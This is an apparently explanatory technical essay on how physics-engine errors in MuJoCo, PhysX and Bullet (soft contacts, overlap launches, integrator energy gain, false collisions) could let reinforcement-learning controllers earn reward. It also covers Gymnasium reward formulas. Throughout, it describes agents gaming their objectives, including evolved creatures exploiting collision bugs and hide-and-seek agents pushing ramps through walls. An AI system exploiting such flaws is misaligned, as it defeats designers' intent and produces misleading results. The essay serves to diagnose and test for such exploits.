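By default, MuJoCo limits time constants to at least two physics steps, because a stiffer spring could make the simulation unstable. HalfCheetah has a 10 ms step, so its contact time constant can't go below 20 ms. In the rerun test, halving the physics step alone leaves the floor exactly as soft as before, and the point mass still rests 0.4 mm deep. The depth drops to about 0.1 mm only when the tester also cuts the time constant to 10 ms. On Hopper, which has a 2 ms step, the time constant can go down to 4 ms and the depth to under 0.02 mm.

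Newer engines have adopted the same rule. *Rigid constraint model*, from the Genesis documentation, states that Genesis follows MuJoCo's convention for these parameters. Newton can run MuJoCo as its solver, and its *MuJoCo Integration* page gives a time constant of 0.02 and a damping ratio of 1 as the fallback if the stiffness or damping is zero or negative. A gait that benefits from a soft floor in MuJoCo might therefore still work in either engine, so rerunning it there would be weak evidence about whether it depends on that softness.

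### Joint limits give way too

A knee in MuJoCo can bend past its stop. The solver treats a joint limit as a frictionless contact, where r is the angle left before the nearer stop and is negative once the joint has passed it. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* describes a very similar penalty formulation for its constraints.

The resting formula also applies to joint limits, with angles in place of distances. Suppose a strong motor drives a light shin against its stop with a torque that would accelerate the free joint at 1,000 radians per second squared. With the same d, T and ζ as before, the joint comes to rest 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.0004 = 0.04 radians past the limit, or about 2.3 degrees. This angle is proportional to the acceleration the torque would give the free joint.

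A model file can set the softness of joint limits separately from that of contacts, so stiffening the floor may leave the joint limits unchanged. To test whether a gait benefits from its joint limits, the tester has to stiffen them too and rerun the policy.

A knee hinge can't separate in MuJoCo, because the engine stores the shin's position as an angle relative to the thigh. Many game engines instead store six coordinates for every body and use constraint forces to hold the joints together. In those engines, a large force can pull the bodies slightly apart at a joint, which is another possible source of error.

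### How PhysX separates overlapping bodies

PhysX, the engine behind NVIDIA's robot simulators, treats contact as a hard constraint. If two bodies overlap, PhysX pushes them apart within the same physics step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. Removing a 20 mm overlap in a 4 ms step requires a speed of 5 metres per second. Under MuJoCo's soft rule, with the worked example's settings, a point mass that starts 20 mm deep never rises faster than about 0.4 metres per second.

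Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, measured this difference. They placed a can in a basket at 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present, and ran the scene in both engines. To estimate how fast each engine removed the overlap, they divided the initial overlap by the speed at which the can left:

| Engine and setting | Estimated time to remove the overlap |
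|---|---|
| PhysX, settings of the RoboTwin benchmark | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, time constant 20 ms (default) | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, time constant 8 ms | 10.6 ms |

The settings matter as much as the engine. With the lower cap, PhysX separates the bodies more gently than MuJoCo does by default, but without a cap it can throw an object out of its container. Some of the overlaps in the benchmark were also false. In the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, PhysX computed that the can was about 2 cm inside the basket wall, although the shapes involved were typically 15 mm apart. A fixed threshold in the collision detection caused the false contact, and the engine then responded to it correctly.

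Overlap is easy to miss in PhysX. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the contact sensor in Isaac Lab, a robot-learning framework that runs on PhysX, reports the force, the duration and an average contact point, but does not measure contact quality. Researchers have to compute separately how deep the feet sink.

### Approximations of friction

In three dimensions, the contact forces that Coulomb's law permits form a round cone. Flat surfaces are easier to compute with, so many engines replace the cone with a pyramid. MuJoCo offers both and uses the pyramid by default, though its documentation says the round cone is closer to physical reality.

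MuJoCo's basic friction pyramid has four edges and fits inside the friction cone. Friction can reach the full μ f_N along an edge, but only μ f_N/√2, or 29% less, halfway between two edges. An Ant would therefore grip better in some compass directions than in others. A planar body such as HalfCheetah slides along only one line, so it loses no friction if an edge points along that line.

*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), by Le Lidec and colleagues, is the broadest study of such shortcuts. They surveyed the contact models in common robot simulators, reimplemented the algorithms in a single open-source program, and identified where each engine relaxes the physical laws. They concluded that some common approximations can severely widen the reality gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the physical robot.

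*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* summarizes how Le Lidec's group classified the models. Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART belong to a family that satisfies the Signorini conditions but neither Coulomb's law nor maximum dissipation, because the pyramid biases friction towards its corners. A second family, the cone complementarity models, has the opposite problem. It satisfies both friction laws but violates the Signorini conditions, so that a sliding body feels a force across a gap of

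h · μ · |v_T|

where h is the physics step and v_T is the sliding speed. A foot that slides at 2 metres per second with μ = 0.5 would float 2 mm above the floor with a 2 ms step, and 10 mm above it with a 10 ms step.

*Kamino* (2026), a paper on a simulator for machines with closed loops of joints, explains in its appendix where such a gap comes from. In the exact law, the test for a sliding contact includes an extra term, proportional to the sliding speed, that stops friction from lifting the body. Leaving out this term makes the equations much easier to solve but links sliding to lifting.

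MuJoCo's model has a similar side effect. Its documentation says that a contact can begin to slip only if it also moves slightly perpendicular to the surface, and calls the effect undesirable but numerically small. It also argues that an object pushed along a soft surface should rise a little anyway. However, *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) mentions earlier observations of non-physical artifacts during slip in MuJoCo.

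Soft friction also lets a loaded foot creep. MuJoCo's rule has damping but no spring in the sideways direction, so it resists sliding but doesn't pull the foot back to where it touched down. With the numbers from the worked example and a moderate sideways push, the foot creeps at a few millimetres per second. That could ruin a delicate grasp, but it is far too slow to explain a HalfCheetah's average speed of several metres per second.

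Errors also arise if the solver stops too soon. Engines compute contact forces iteratively, and *Validating Robotics Simulators* reports that Bullet may return an intermediate result once it reaches a fixed number of iterations. MuJoCo's default method usually needs about five iterations and rarely more than twenty. Some solvers, including an older one that MuJoCo still offers, update the forces one after another. According to the MuJoCo documentation, this breaks symmetry even when the physics is symmetric. Rerunning the simulation with more iterations or a different solver can test for such errors without changing the physics step or the floor.

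### Errors from moving in steps

Once the engine has the accelerations, it has to turn them into motion. The simplest workable rule is semi-implicit Euler:

v_new = v + h a
q_new = q + h v_new

Here q is the position and h is the physics step. The explicit version uses the old speed in the second line. MuJoCo doesn't offer the explicit version because the semi-implicit version is strictly better.

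The choice of integrator affects how much energy a body keeps when it hops. If a body leaves the ground at 2 metres per second and gravity is the only force, it should land at the same speed. Under semi-implicit Euler it lands slower by gh, the gravitational acceleration times the time step. With a 10 ms step this is 0.098 metres per second, so the body loses nearly 10% of its kinetic energy on every hop. With a 2 ms step it loses about 2%. Under explicit Euler it would land faster by the same amount, gaining energy on every hop.

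Integration errors can therefore help or hinder a gait. The MuJoCo documentation describes a complicated pendulum that should conserve energy. The simulated pendulum diverges quickly under two of the engine's integrators, loses energy under another, and conserves it well under fourth-order Runge–Kutta, which computes the accelerations four times per step. A fast-spinning free body with an uneven shape can also gain energy if the integrator handles its rotational forces crudely.

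Contacts make the errors larger because the forces change quickly. If the point mass from the worked example hits the floor at 1 metre per second, it sinks 7.4 mm before it turns back, according to the exact solution of the spring equation. Semi-implicit Euler with a 2 ms step gives between 6.0 and 7.5 mm, depending on how deep the mass already was when the engine first detected the contact. These figures ignore gravity, which matters little here.

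With a 10 ms step the result is much worse, because the damping term removes the whole landing speed in a single step. The mass sinks no further than the depth at which the engine first detects the contact, which can be anywhere from 0 to 10 mm depending on when in the step it lands. HalfCheetah's physics step is 10 ms, although its landings also depend on its legs, contact settings and integrator.

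How quickly such errors shrink with the step size h depends on the method's order n, because the accumulated error is proportional to hⁿ. Halving the step divides the error by sixteen in a fourth-order method but only by two in Euler's method, which is first-order. A suspect gait could therefore keep much of the return it gains from these errors even at half the step. Rerunning the policy at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the original step is more informative, because it shows whether the return keeps falling.

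### Five engines compared

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran the same models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. They disclosed that they had developed MuJoCo, and they offered to share their code so that others could check the results. To keep the comparison fair, they allowed only hinge joints, simple rounded shapes, flat ground and basic friction.

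The four models were a robot hand and arm with 35 joints holding a capsule, a humanoid that falls over and wiggles on the floor, a swinging chain of five links, and a heap of 27 loose capsules.

Their main measure was consistency. For each engine, they computed a reference motion with a tiny step of 1/64 ms. They then restarted the engine from points along that motion with larger steps, up to 32 ms, and measured how far the bodies strayed from the reference over a short stretch. They kept the stretches short because such systems can be nearly chaotic, and even two accurate simulations will eventually drift apart.

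MuJoCo was the most consistent engine by orders of magnitude, and PhysX and Havok were the least. The speed results were more mixed:

| Engine | Humanoid, thousand steps per second | 27 capsules, thousand steps per second | Largest step that kept the capsule in the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 14.5 | 3.6 | 16 ms |
| ODE | 9.1 | 23.7 | 0.25 ms |
| Havok | 5.0 | 6.2 | not tested |
| Bullet | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0.03 ms |
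| PhysX | 3.8 | 5.2 | 2 ms |

The last column is accurate only to a factor of two, because Erez and colleagues doubled the step each time. With a small enough step, the simulated hand held the capsule in every engine they tested. With larger steps, they write, the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model", in which the hand drops the capsule. This is the strongest evidence here that the size of the physics step alone can determine whether a behaviour works, and it concerns contacts, where locomotion is also most vulnerable.

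In energy tests without contacts, MuJoCo's Runge–Kutta integrator did better by orders of magnitude, but it lost this advantage once contacts were present. The engines that store six coordinates per body conserved the overall momentum of a floating humanoid better than MuJoCo did. In 2015, PhysX and Havok left out Coriolis forces, which act on moving parts of a rotating body, so some of their simulated motion was wrong at any step size.

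A high consistency score does not show that a simulation is realistic. An engine with an unrealistically soft floor could score perfectly if it computed the same motion at every step size. MuJoCo's high score does mean that its time-stepping errors were small on these models, which weakens the general suspicion that its benchmark gaits must get their speed from such errors. But the humanoid in the test followed fixed, wave-like torques, whereas a trained policy has had millions of steps in which to find the unusual movements where the errors are largest.

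The numbers are also more than ten years old, and newer comparisons are narrower. The can-and-basket test by Zhou and colleagues covers recent versions of two engines but involves only a single object and no legs. They also note that engines disagree when reproducing recorded impacts of real objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out a practical difficulty in comparing engines by name. None of the papers introducing the engines states a default physics step, and the three that mention a step give it only for a particular experiment.

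For walking, Erez and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found no significant differences between ODE, Bullet and the commercial engines Havok and Vortex. The comparison used SIMBICON, a hand-designed walking controller, and they attribute the result to its robustness. A policy trained in only one engine has had no comparable pressure to tolerate another engine's errors.

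## How can a controller turn a numerical error into movement?

A policy cannot change the engine, but its commands determine how fast a foot hits the floor, how hard a joint hits its limit and how often the torques reverse. These factors make the engine's numerical errors larger or smaller. If a larger error moves the body forward, training will favour the commands that cause it.

There are four plausible routes from an error to movement.

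| Route | Engine error | Commands that trigger it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | the engine removes an overlap too fast | press a limb deep into the floor or another limb | observed in evolved jumpers; forum reports for trained robots |
| Vibration | the engine pushes a sunken foot out with too much energy | reverse the torques rapidly | observed in evolved soft robots |
| Joint limit | the stop returns more energy than it absorbed | swing a joint hard into its stop | derived only |
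| Coarse step | each physics step adds a little energy | large torques that alternate in sign | observed in evolved swimmers |

In correct physics, a runner gets its energy from its motors and from any height it loses. A fixed floor can return energy it has absorbed but can't supply more. All four routes break this rule, so a tester can find when surplus energy appears by logging the motors' work and the body's energy at every physics step. A rerun shows only whether the gait needs that surplus.

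### Launching from an overlap

If an engine removes an overlap of depth δ within one physics step h, it pushes the surfaces apart at a speed of δ/h. A foot that comes down at speed u sinks at most uh before the engine detects the overlap, so it leaves at no more than u, and a quick stamp alone adds no energy. The body can gain energy only if the overlap is deeper than the foot's speed could produce in one step, or if the engine pushes harder than is needed to remove the overlap.

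When Zhou and colleagues dropped a heavy cube on a light one in PhysX, the overlap between the cubes reached 32 mm. Separating them in one 2 ms step requires a speed of 16 metres per second, but the light cube left at 63 metres per second. In MuJoCo and in a third simulator that guarantees no overlap at the end of a step, nothing moved much faster than 3 metres per second. A heavy torso that drives a light foot into the floor is a similar arrangement, although the test included no legged body.

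A policy could trigger the error by letting the torso drop while a leg straightens beneath it, or by pressing one limb against another. In HalfCheetah, each metre of forward movement adds 20 to the return before the torque penalty, even if the body is flying rather than running.

Karl Sims bred some of his simulated creatures for jumping, and Lehman and colleagues recount that they evolved to exploit a bug in his collision code. When a creature struck two corners of its own body together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Sims fixed the bug, and later creatures moved by legitimate means. A search for height can therefore find a physics error that launches the creature, though this error was specific to Sims's code.

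*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021) warns that robot policies can perform well in simulation by generating hard impacts, which exploit weaknesses in the contact model and transfer poorly to the real system. The method therefore penalizes foot forces above a threshold. Poor transfer is consistent with the simulator adding energy and launching the robot, but also with a contact model that gets hard landings wrong without adding energy.

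The best way to test for a launch is to change how fast the engine separates overlapping bodies. A tester can lower the cap on separation speed in PhysX or raise the contact time constant in MuJoCo. A gait that depends on launches should then lose height and speed. Shrinking the physics step h is usually the cleanest change, but it can give misleading results here. Although a smaller step reduces overlap caused by fast movement, halving h doubles the launch speed δ/h if the overlap has a fixed depth δ.

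### Robots that learned to fly in PyBullet

A thread on the PyBullet forum contains reports of launches by trained robots. The first is from tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, who trained a humanoid with PPO and a curiosity reward, which typically favours unfamiliar states. The humanoid eventually learned to fly, and the post links to a video.

Two other users describe something similar. One was training a quadruped to jump and writes that it learned to fly, as if it had found a way to generate lift with its motors. The other has a robot that shoots into the air when it starts to fall over. That post doesn't mention training, so it may describe an ordinary instability that no policy learned to use.

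Erwin Coumans, Bullet's main developer, replied that such behaviour can have various causes, such as joint limits, excessive forces or torques, and too large a time step. He suggested smaller torques and a smaller time step. Nobody in the thread posted the result of trying either.

This is very weak evidence about the cause. The posts don't include returns, physics settings or the number of runs, and Coumans was listing possibilities without examining anyone's code. "Flying" might even mean a very high jump by a robot with unrealistically strong motors, in which case the simulated physics would be correct.

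Sustained flight would be different, because it can't happen in correct physics without air or an outside force. Once a body has left the ground, its motors can move its parts relative to one another, but its centre of mass has to accelerate downwards at 9.81 m/s². A plot of the centre of mass during one flight would therefore show whether something was wrong. Rerunning the simulation with a smaller time step, gentler contacts or softer joint limits would then help find the cause.

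A better-documented PyBullet case comes from *Robust High-speed Running for Quadruped Robots via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which researchers trained policies that set a quadruped's joint positions directly. They varied how stiffly the motors followed the commands and trained at least three policies for each stiffness setting. Every setting could produce fast, stable but unnatural-looking running in PyBullet, and the policies did not transfer well to a second simulator. Limiting the joints' range didn't help.

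The paper suggests that the policies may have exploited the simulator's dynamics. They failed repeatedly, so a single unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the result. But the policies could simply have been fragile, as is possible with any change of engine.

### Vibrating across the floor

Vibration can produce movement without any numerical error. A vibrating toy, for example, can cross a table because friction depends on load. When the toy bounces up, its feet press less on the table and slide easily, and when it comes down, they grip. If its weight swings forward during the grip and back during the slide, the toy creeps forward.

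An error in the physics engine can supply the energy for a bounce, as in the earlier example of a Hopper that taps its foot into the floor. The motors then only have to push the body forward at the right moment.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case that Nick Cheney and colleagues observed in simulated soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, the simulator took longer physics steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The engine corrected this by pushing them back up, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

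This matches the rumoured vibrating benchmark gait more closely than Sims's twitching swimmers do. The researchers removed it by increasing the damping at the ground, raising the minimum size of a creature and changing how the simulator chose its physics step. These changes are consistent with the explanation, but the researchers didn't report the effect of each one. A policy for one of the standard bodies also can't lengthen the physics step that the designer chose.

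The control step limits how fast a policy can make the body vibrate by reversing its commands. A full cycle takes at least two control steps, which is 0.1 seconds in HalfCheetah and 0.016 seconds in Hopper, so a policy can command at most 10 cycles a second in HalfCheetah and about 60 in Hopper. Any faster vibration must come from the contacts.

Full torque on all six joints reduces a HalfCheetah's reward by 0.6 per step, so a vibrating gait scores higher than standing still once it drifts forward at more than 0.6 metres per second on average. It would still score far below a good run, so it is more likely to be a local optimum than a record score.

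The test for this route is to rerun the simulation with progressively smaller physics steps while keeping the control step fixed. The depth a foot sinks before detection shrinks in proportion to the physics step, so a drift that depends on that depth should slow as the step is cut to a half, a quarter and an eighth of its original size. A toy-like drift should largely remain.

A gait that survives a smaller physics step may still depend on other errors in the physics. The policy for a robotic fish in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) settled on a small, rapid flutter. The simulator's simplified water model ignored the effects of earlier flow and couldn't distinguish this flutter from a large, slow stroke. The real motor did not reproduce the commanded flutter. A smaller physics step wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the error was in the water equation, not in how the simulator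 solved it.

Sliding feet alone do not show that a controller is exploiting an engine error. *Non-Smooth Newton Methods for Deformable Multi-Body Dynamics* (2019) describes a simulated humanoid that changed direction quickly by letting its feet switch between gripping and slipping. The paper presents this as a success for its contact solver. Real shoes also grip and slip, and nothing in the description suggests an engine error.

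### Bouncing off a joint limit

Time-stepping can make a joint limit add energy, though softness alone cannot. The effect depends on the limit's time constant T relative to the physics step h.

Suppose a joint passes its stop at speed u and has overshot by an angle δ when the engine first detects it. With MuJoCo's soft-constraint rule, a damping ratio of 1 and no motor torque, one step of semi-implicit Euler gives the joint a return speed of

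w = (2h/T − 1)u + hδ/T²

The overshoot δ can't exceed uh, the angle the joint covers in one step. Two cases follow:

- If T = 2h, the first term vanishes and w = δ/(4h), which is at most u/4. The joint gets back no more than a sixteenth of its energy.
- If T = h, then w = u + δ/h, which lies between u and 2u. The joint can come back with up to four times the energy it brought.

MuJoCo's default minimum for T is 2h, so the engine blocks the second case unless someone turns that check off. The same rule governs frictionless contacts, and Zhou and colleagues report a result consistent with it. When they disabled the check in a scene with a 4 ms step, the simulation diverged with time constants of both 4 ms and 1 ms.

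This makes a controller less likely to turn errors at joint limits into movement in MuJoCo than people often assume. However, the calculation covers only one joint, and several limits and contacts acting together could behave differently. Other engines handle limits in other ways and may lack this protection.

To exploit the numerical error, a policy would drive a leg into its joint limit at full torque and time the rebound so that the foot pushes off the floor. The HalfCheetah reward has no penalty for touching a joint limit, so the policy would receive full reward for any extra speed.

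There are signs that trained policies reach their joint limits, but no signs that they gain from it. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports that earlier versions of a quadruped controller reached a limit for a single timestep, and that the developers added a large penalty to stop this. Either a rebound or an ordinary long stride could produce such a brief touch. To distinguish them, a tester could raise the time constant of the limits alone, rerun the policy and log the joint's energy before and after each touch.

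### Large torques and a coarse physics step

The twitching of Sims's swimmers is the best-known gait that exploits time-stepping errors. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler method, and creatures swam unrealistically fast by quickly twitching small body parts. If this was the explicit Euler method, a short calculation shows why small parts and quick twitches would help.

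Because explicit Euler moves a part at its old speed v, a force F on a part of mass m does work Fvh over the step. But the part's speed rises by Fh/m, and its kinetic energy rises by

Fvh + (Fh)²/(2m)

The second term is energy that comes from numerical error. It depends on the square of the force, so it stays positive when the force reverses. A part that twitches back and forth therefore gains energy on every step. The term is also divided by the mass, so a light part gains more energy than a heavy one under the same force.

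If a force of 20 newtons that keeps changing direction acts on a 0.1 kg limb, the simulation adds 0.2 joules of surplus energy in each 10 ms step, or 20 watts. Halving the step to 5 ms quarters the energy added per step but doubles the number of steps per second, so the surplus falls to 10 watts. The swimmer would slow down if the simulation were rerun with smaller and smaller steps.

With MuJoCo's semi-implicit Euler, this error has the same size but the opposite sign, so the part gains less energy in each step than the force supplies. Alternating torques alone should therefore lose energy in MuJoCo. To gain energy, the policy would need forces that change with speed or position during the step, such as those on a fast-spinning limb or from a stiff contact.

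A coarse time step can also make a simulation fail. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, repeated Sims's experiments using a commercial engine with a step of 0.05 seconds, five times HalfCheetah's. Some creatures moved with forces and speeds that the engine couldn't resolve, and their body parts appeared to blow apart in random directions. The program counted the engine's warnings and checked for high speeds to detect such runs, then aborted them.

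An explosion is useless as a gait because the body doesn't recover from it. But if the score is distance travelled, a single explosion might still outscore a whole episode of careful crawling. Taylor and Massey aborted the runs that exploded, so their account doesn't show whether selection would have favoured them.

Designers can allow large torques simply because they help policies learn. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reviews an experiment that multiplied the default torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Higher limits led to higher returns, while policies with low limits often got stuck or failed to walk. Stronger motors should make a body faster in correct physics too, so the result isn't evidence of an exploit. Coumans's advice to reduce the torques is a sensible repair, but it is a poor test for an exploit because it weakens the body as well as reducing the numerical error.

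### A trained exploit in MuJoCo

The clearest contact exploit by trained agents in MuJoCo comes from a game of hide-and-seek. For *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained two teams in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, describes three tricks the agents learned, each with a different cause.

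In one case, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever. The physics was correct, but the reward was faulty because the rules did not yet discourage leaving the area. In another case, agents surfed on top of boxes because the designers let them apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The engine correctly simulated this unrealistic model.

The third was a real physics exploit. The hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, and it passed through the wall to where the seekers could no longer use it. A solid ramp can't pass through a solid wall, so this case hardly needs a rerun to confirm the exploit. It shows that reinforcement learning can find and use a contact error in MuJoCo when the error helps an agent win, but not that a running body can gain speed from one.

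### A measured launch: the can and the basket

The most thorough study of a contact error involves robot arms, not legs. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues presented SimuGuard, a tool that checks simulated robot tests for physics errors. They applied it mainly to RoboTwin, a set of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, simulated in PhysX with a 4 ms time step. One policy they tested was LingBot-VA, which predicts future video along with its actions.

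In one episode, LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within a single physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out and the test recorded a failure.

SimuGuard records every object's position, speed and contacts at each physics step. It looks for an object that has just touched something and then changes speed by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step, an acceleration about nine times that of gravity. The object must also be moving faster than 0.5 metres per second and travel at least 4 cm. The tool then discards cases that a fall could explain and cases where the robot pushed the object indirectly, through another body. It calls the remaining cases "contact artifacts".

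Five robotics engineers reviewed clips of the can task and judged 37 of the 40 events flagged by the detector physically implausible, compared with none of 20 difficult comparison clips. The detector was much less reliable on two other sets of tasks, where fewer than a third of the checked flags were real. It would also need changes before it could work on a runner, because a runner's own motors rapidly accelerate its feet after every contact.

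SimuGuard can replay an episode from the first step using its random seed and recorded motor commands. In one check, all 96 replayed failures matched the originals bit for bit. The tool can also change a single setting 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, leaving everything earlier identical.

The late switch mattered. When Zhou and colleagues limited the separation speed from the first step, even the two can-task failures without an artifact became successes, because small early differences had changed the whole episode. A rerun of a gait usually changes the physics from the start, which is another reason to run ordinary gaits through the same changes.

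**The false contact.** Across 99 artifacts in the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket. The engine tried to remove it within one step, which requires a speed of

0.0215 m / 0.004 s ≈ 5.4 m/s

The measured change in the can's speed was 4.36 metres per second. The arithmetic is only a rough guide, since a reported overlap of 27.5 mm would give about 7 metres per second, but the can with that overlap reached 22 metres per second.

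Most of the overlaps that Zhou and colleagues traced were the false contacts mentioned earlier. These come from a threshold in GJK, the method PhysX uses to find the closest points of two shapes. GJK narrows the search to smaller and smaller features, including triangles. PhysX 5.3.1 treats a triangle as a line if the square of twice its area is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, with lengths in metres. This limit is the same whatever the size of the shapes, and a right triangle with two 1.8 cm sides falls below it.

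The small pieces of a thin basket wall produce such triangles. The search then stops early with the wrong points, and a later stage chooses a face on the wrong side of the wall. PhysX adds the real gap to the thickness of the wall piece and reports the sum as an overlap. In a test, the much smaller threshold from version 5.4.0 removed all 20 false contacts and left the depth of four real ones unchanged.

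The test with 300 can positions that gave the removal times for PhysX and MuJoCo starts from real overlaps. It also measures how often each engine throws the can, which Zhou and colleagues defined as the can reaching 1 metre per second and moving at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
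| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, time constant 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

MuJoCo's low figure depends on its soft default contact, and stiffer contact raised the figure from 5% to 42%. By default, Bullet responded much like MuJoCo and pushed the can out of a 20 mm overlap at about 1 metre per second. Stronger error correction raised that speed to about 10 metres per second. A launch in PyBullet is therefore plausible under some settings, though these results don't show what happened to the flying humanoid.

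The response in PhysX also had a sharp threshold. The median exit speed was 0.13 metres per second when the overlap was below 10 mm, and 9.4 metres per second when it was 10 mm or more. If a foot and a floor behaved like the can and the basket, the foot would have to come down at 2.5 metres per second to reach that threshold before detection with a 4 ms step.

The usual advice for collision problems would have only partly helped in the can task. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision*, part of the PhysX documentation, recommends heavier objects, a lower separation speed and a larger contact offset, which is the distance at which the engine starts to prepare for a collision. In the can task, however, the remedy was a smaller offset. Cutting it from 10 mm to 1 mm left artifacts in only 4 of 37 episodes. Heavier cans fixed fewer failures than a lower separation speed did.

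LingBot-VA failed 44 times on five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact, though the artifacts did not necessarily cause all 40. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 failures and limited the object's separation speed to 1 metre per second for 0.3 seconds around the artifact, 21 became successes. Of the 19 episodes that had succeeded despite an artifact, 10 became failures under the same limit, perhaps because some ejected cans had originally landed back in the basket. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. The limit changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without an artifact.

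Repairing the collision threshold had a clearer effect. In new episodes on the same five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times out of 100, compared with 89 in the original engine, and no episode contained an artifact. The repair also changed the ranking of five models, raising its correlation with their ranking on a real robot from 0.40 to 0.97, although five models are too few to make either correlation precise.

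The error generally harmed the policy. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact positions of the objects, failed in the same way, so the artifacts were not a trick LingBot-VA had learned. On two other sets of tasks, both run on MuJoCo, artifacts were rare and slow, with 7 in 700 episodes and none faster than 1.6 metres per second.

### When a similar error would earn reward

The can task rewards a can that stays in the basket, so the policy fails if it throws the can out. The same event would raise the score if the reward were for speed or height. An object launched straight up at 5.4 metres per second rises about 1.5 metres, which would be an excellent score in a jumping task.

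If an engine error launched HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, at that speed and at 45 degrees, it would travel 2.9 metres in just under 0.8 seconds and add about 59 to the return. If it launched again immediately after every landing, its return over the episode would be about 3,800 before the torque penalty. The best policy from Mania and colleagues' random search scored 6,722. Training would therefore favour launches of this size in a policy that has not yet learned to run, but they wouldn't explain a record score.

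Reinforcement learning also steers a controller away from commands that lead to harmful errors and towards those that lead to helpful ones, so an error that is rare in ordinary movement can become common during training. LingBot-VA was not learning during the tests, so it could not learn to avoid or exploit the errors it encountered. A low rate of artifacts in manipulation tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in locomotion.

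Training finds an error more easily when the reward for exploiting it grows gradually. The energy that explicit Euler wrongly adds grows smoothly with the force, so a slightly stronger twitch brings slightly more reward and the search can improve step by step. A PhysX launch brings almost no reward below 10 mm of overlap, so exploration has to cross that threshold by chance. A search can also find abrupt errors, as Sims's jumpers show.

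The policy then has to trigger the error again on the next stride. A false contact that depends on the exact position of a small triangle would be hard to reproduce with a running leg, but a floor that always pushes too hard would be much easier to use. In Ant and Humanoid, a big launch can also forfeit the rest of the reward because episodes end if the torso rises too high, but HalfCheetah has no such limit.

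## What do the reward and termination rules pay for, and what did revisions change?

An engine error helps a policy only if the reward formula credits the resulting movement and the termination rule lets the episode continue. The same rules determine how well an unwanted gait can score when the physics is correct. For the five standard bodies, these rules are short enough to check by hand, and they contain some odd incentives and a few mistakes that lasted for years.

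### The current formulas

In version 5, the current version of the Gymnasium tasks, the reward for each control step is

forward term + survival bonus − control cost − contact cost

The Farama Foundation documents the defaults below. Here v is the forward speed over the step in metres per second, a² is the sum of squared motor commands, and F² is the sum of squared contact forces.

| Body | Forward term | Survival bonus | Control cost | Contact cost | Episode ends early if |
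|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | v | none | 0.1 a² | none | never |
| Hopper | v | 1 | 0.001 a² | none | torso at or below 0.7 m, tilt of 0.2 radians or more, or another state value at or beyond ±100 |
| Walker2d | v | 1 | 0.001 a² | none | torso not between 0.8 and 2.0 m, or tilt of 1 radian or more |
| Ant | v | 1 | 0.5 a² | 0.0005 F², each force limited to ±1 | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m, or a state value is no longer finite |
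| Humanoid | 1.25 v | 5 | 0.1 a² | 0.0000005 F², capped | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |

The forward term adds speed once per control step, so the reward for moving one metre depends on the step's length. Hopper's control step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a metre earns 1/0.008 = 125 points. The other columns below follow from the formulas, assuming an episode of 1,000 steps.

| Body | Points per metre | Bonus for a full episode | Largest possible control cost per episode | Speed that earns as much as the bonus |
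|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 0 | 600 | no bonus |
| Hopper | 125 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 m/s |
| Walker2d | 125 | 1,000 | 6 | 1 m/s |
| Ant | 20 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1 m/s |
| Humanoid | 83 | 5,000 | 272 | 4 m/s |

The control cost hardly affects the total reward in Hopper and Walker2d, so jitter goes almost unpenalized. A Hopper could run all three motors at full torque for a whole episode, reversing them at every step, and lose only 3 points. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for this task.

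If an untrained Ant policy draws each command uniformly between −1 and 1, the control cost averages 1.33 per step, which exceeds the survival bonus. The easiest early improvement is therefore to move less, and an Ant that stands still with its motors off scores nearly 1,000 points.

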